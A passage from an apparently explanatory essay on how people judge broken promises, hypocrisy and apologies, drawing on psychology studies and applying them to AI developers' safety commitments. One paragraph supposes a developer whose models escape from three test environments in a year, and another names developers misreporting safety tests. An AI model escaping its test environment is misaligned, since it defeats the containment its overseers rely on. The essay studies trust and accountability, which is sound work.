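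However, this comparison mixes two things. Customers who heard "no AI" and then discovered AL learned both that the insurer had lied and that a machine had helped decide their cover. Comparing insurers that behaved the same way separates the two. Among insurers that used AI, those that denied it scored 0.37 points lower than those that disclosed it, so people did punish this lie, even though it had seemed to have no effect. Among insurers that didn't use AI, those that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than those that told the truth. This larger drop may partly reflect a dislike of insurers that advertise AI. Averaging the two differences cancels out any fixed dislike of AI and leaves a penalty of 0.66 points for saying one thing and doing another.

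People gave companies very little credit for being honest about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of people wanted companies to have to disclose their use of AI, but the insurer that disclosed it scored 2.49, only slightly better than the 2.12 for the one that hid it and got caught. An insurer that hid it successfully would presumably score 3.39, the same as one that used no AI. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected score from hiding it is 2.12*p* + 3.39(1 − *p*), so an insurer that cared only about its ratings would hide its use of AI unless *p* was above about 71%.

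Participants also reported feeling betrayed when nobody had lied to them. Betrayal ratings averaged 5.06 out of 7 for the honest insurer that used AI and 4.37 for the honest insurer that didn't. The disappointing payment was probably enough to produce the feeling. People seem to have overreacted in these two cases, unless the insurer had misled them about how much it would pay.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

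Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. A cheater who condemns cheating leads others to assume that she doesn't cheat, and gains a reputation she hasn't earned. Other possible explanations are that hypocrisy is inconsistent, that it shows weak will, or that the hypocrite knowingly does wrong.

They tested this in five studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters who might cheat in an exam, take performance-enhancing drugs, miss a deadline or have an affair. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it. In the third, people thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning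 the practice than of one who had directly lied about doing it.

The fourth study tested "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. If people objected to inconsistency itself, they should have judged honest hypocrites more harshly. The fifth study found that admitting to a different but equally serious misdeed did not help.

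Much of the public's reaction to hypocrisy fits the evidence. If people think better of someone for condemning misconduct, learning that she engages in it should at least return their opinion to where it was. It is harder to defend judging hypocrites more harshly than liars. Suppose one developer publicly condemns rivals for skipping safety tests and then skips one itself, while another says its model passed a test it never took. People might well be angrier with the first developer, but they have more reason to doubt the second developer's next report.

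The study also suggests that a developer can protect its reputation by admitting exactly where it falls short. But such candour may count against the developer when it makes the promise. SPSP, a society for personality and social psychologists, describes research by Huppert and colleagues (2023) in which people who admitted to nuanced moral views suffered more socially than hypocrites did. Jordan's honest hypocrites still endorsed a strict standard and confessed to breaking it, whereas someone with a nuanced view accepts exceptions from the start.

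If people react to companies in the same way, a developer that says "We will always test every model" will win more goodwill than one that says "We will test every model unless a competitor forces us to skip testing." But the second promise is easier to rely on if it accurately describes what the developer will do. Preferring the first promise encourages developers to promise more than they intend to deliver.

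### What an apology restores

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues studied how people regain trust. Participants judged an applicant for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some versions alleged that the applicant didn't know the rules, which raised doubts about competence, and others that the error was deliberate, which raised doubts about integrity. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologies restored trust better when competence was in doubt, and denials worked better when integrity was.

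This is because people generalise more from dishonesty than from mistakes. Even a competent accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so people infer little about her ability from one mistake, and they take an apology as a sign that she will be more careful. But they assume that an honest accountant never falsifies returns, so a single admission can convince them that she is dishonest, and her regret does little to offset it.

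When a developer supplies most of the evidence about itself, people are roughly right to react more strongly to dishonesty than to incompetence, but this habit can make them too forgiving of incompetence. If a developer's models escape from three test environments in a year and it apologises sincerely each time, someone who accepts each apology separately may miss that the three failures together show the developer can't contain its models.

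The difference also gives a dishonest developer a reason to describe a broken promise as a technical mistake, or to deny it. But Kim and colleagues found that when later evidence established guilt, an earlier apology had served the accused person better than a denial. Auditors who can read internal records help establish what happened, and so make false denials riskier.

An apology can restore people's trust in a developer without restoring the grounds for it. In the invented figures, 95 keepers and 150 non-keepers had broken a promise, so a developer in this group had a 39% chance of being a keeper. Suppose 90% of those keepers and 80% of the non-keepers then apologise. An apology should raise the estimate only to about 42%, because non-keepers apologise almost as often as keepers. If it makes people as confident as they were before the breach, when the estimate was 76%, most of their renewed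 trust has no basis.

Suppose instead that 60% of the keepers let an independent auditor examine how the breach happened, but only 15% of the non-keepers do. A developer that accepts the audit then has about a 72% chance of being a keeper, even before the auditor reports. Even if it never apologised and people still resented it, they would have much better reason to trust it than a developer that apologised well and changed nothing. After a failure of competence, the best evidence is a demonstration that the repair works, for instance that a model can no longer escape when testers give it the same opportunity.

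### What is missing

None of these experiments tested how people react when an AI developer breaks a promise about safety. The companies in the Singapore study never broke one. The insurer lied about using AI, but it didn't develop the AI. Jordan and colleagues studied private individuals, and Kim and colleagues studied a job applicant. Lalot told Kern that researchers still need to study whether broken trust affects people's later dealings with chatbots.

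The results may not carry over to AI developers' promises. The people who made a promise may have left the company by the time it matters, and a large company can find a plausible reason for almost any change. Most of the public never read the promise and may hear about it only when a journalist reports the breach, so they can be indignant about a commitment they never relied on. Others may have taken a job at the company because of it.

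In a direct test, researchers would give participants a precise promise, such as Larkfield's promise to have an outside laboratory test every model. One group would then learn that Larkfield had kept the promise, a second that it had revised the promise with 90 days' notice, a third that it had broken the promise and admitted this, and a fourth that it had broken the promise and tried to hide this. Half of each of the last two groups would also read an apology. Researchers could then measure how much each group trusted Larkfield's next promise and whether they still believed the test results Larkfield reported.

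Such an experiment would show how people react, but not how strongly they should. To judge that, researchers would also need to know how often developers that break or revise one promise break the next. Few developers have made promises precise enough to tally, and the oldest safety frameworks date only from 2023.
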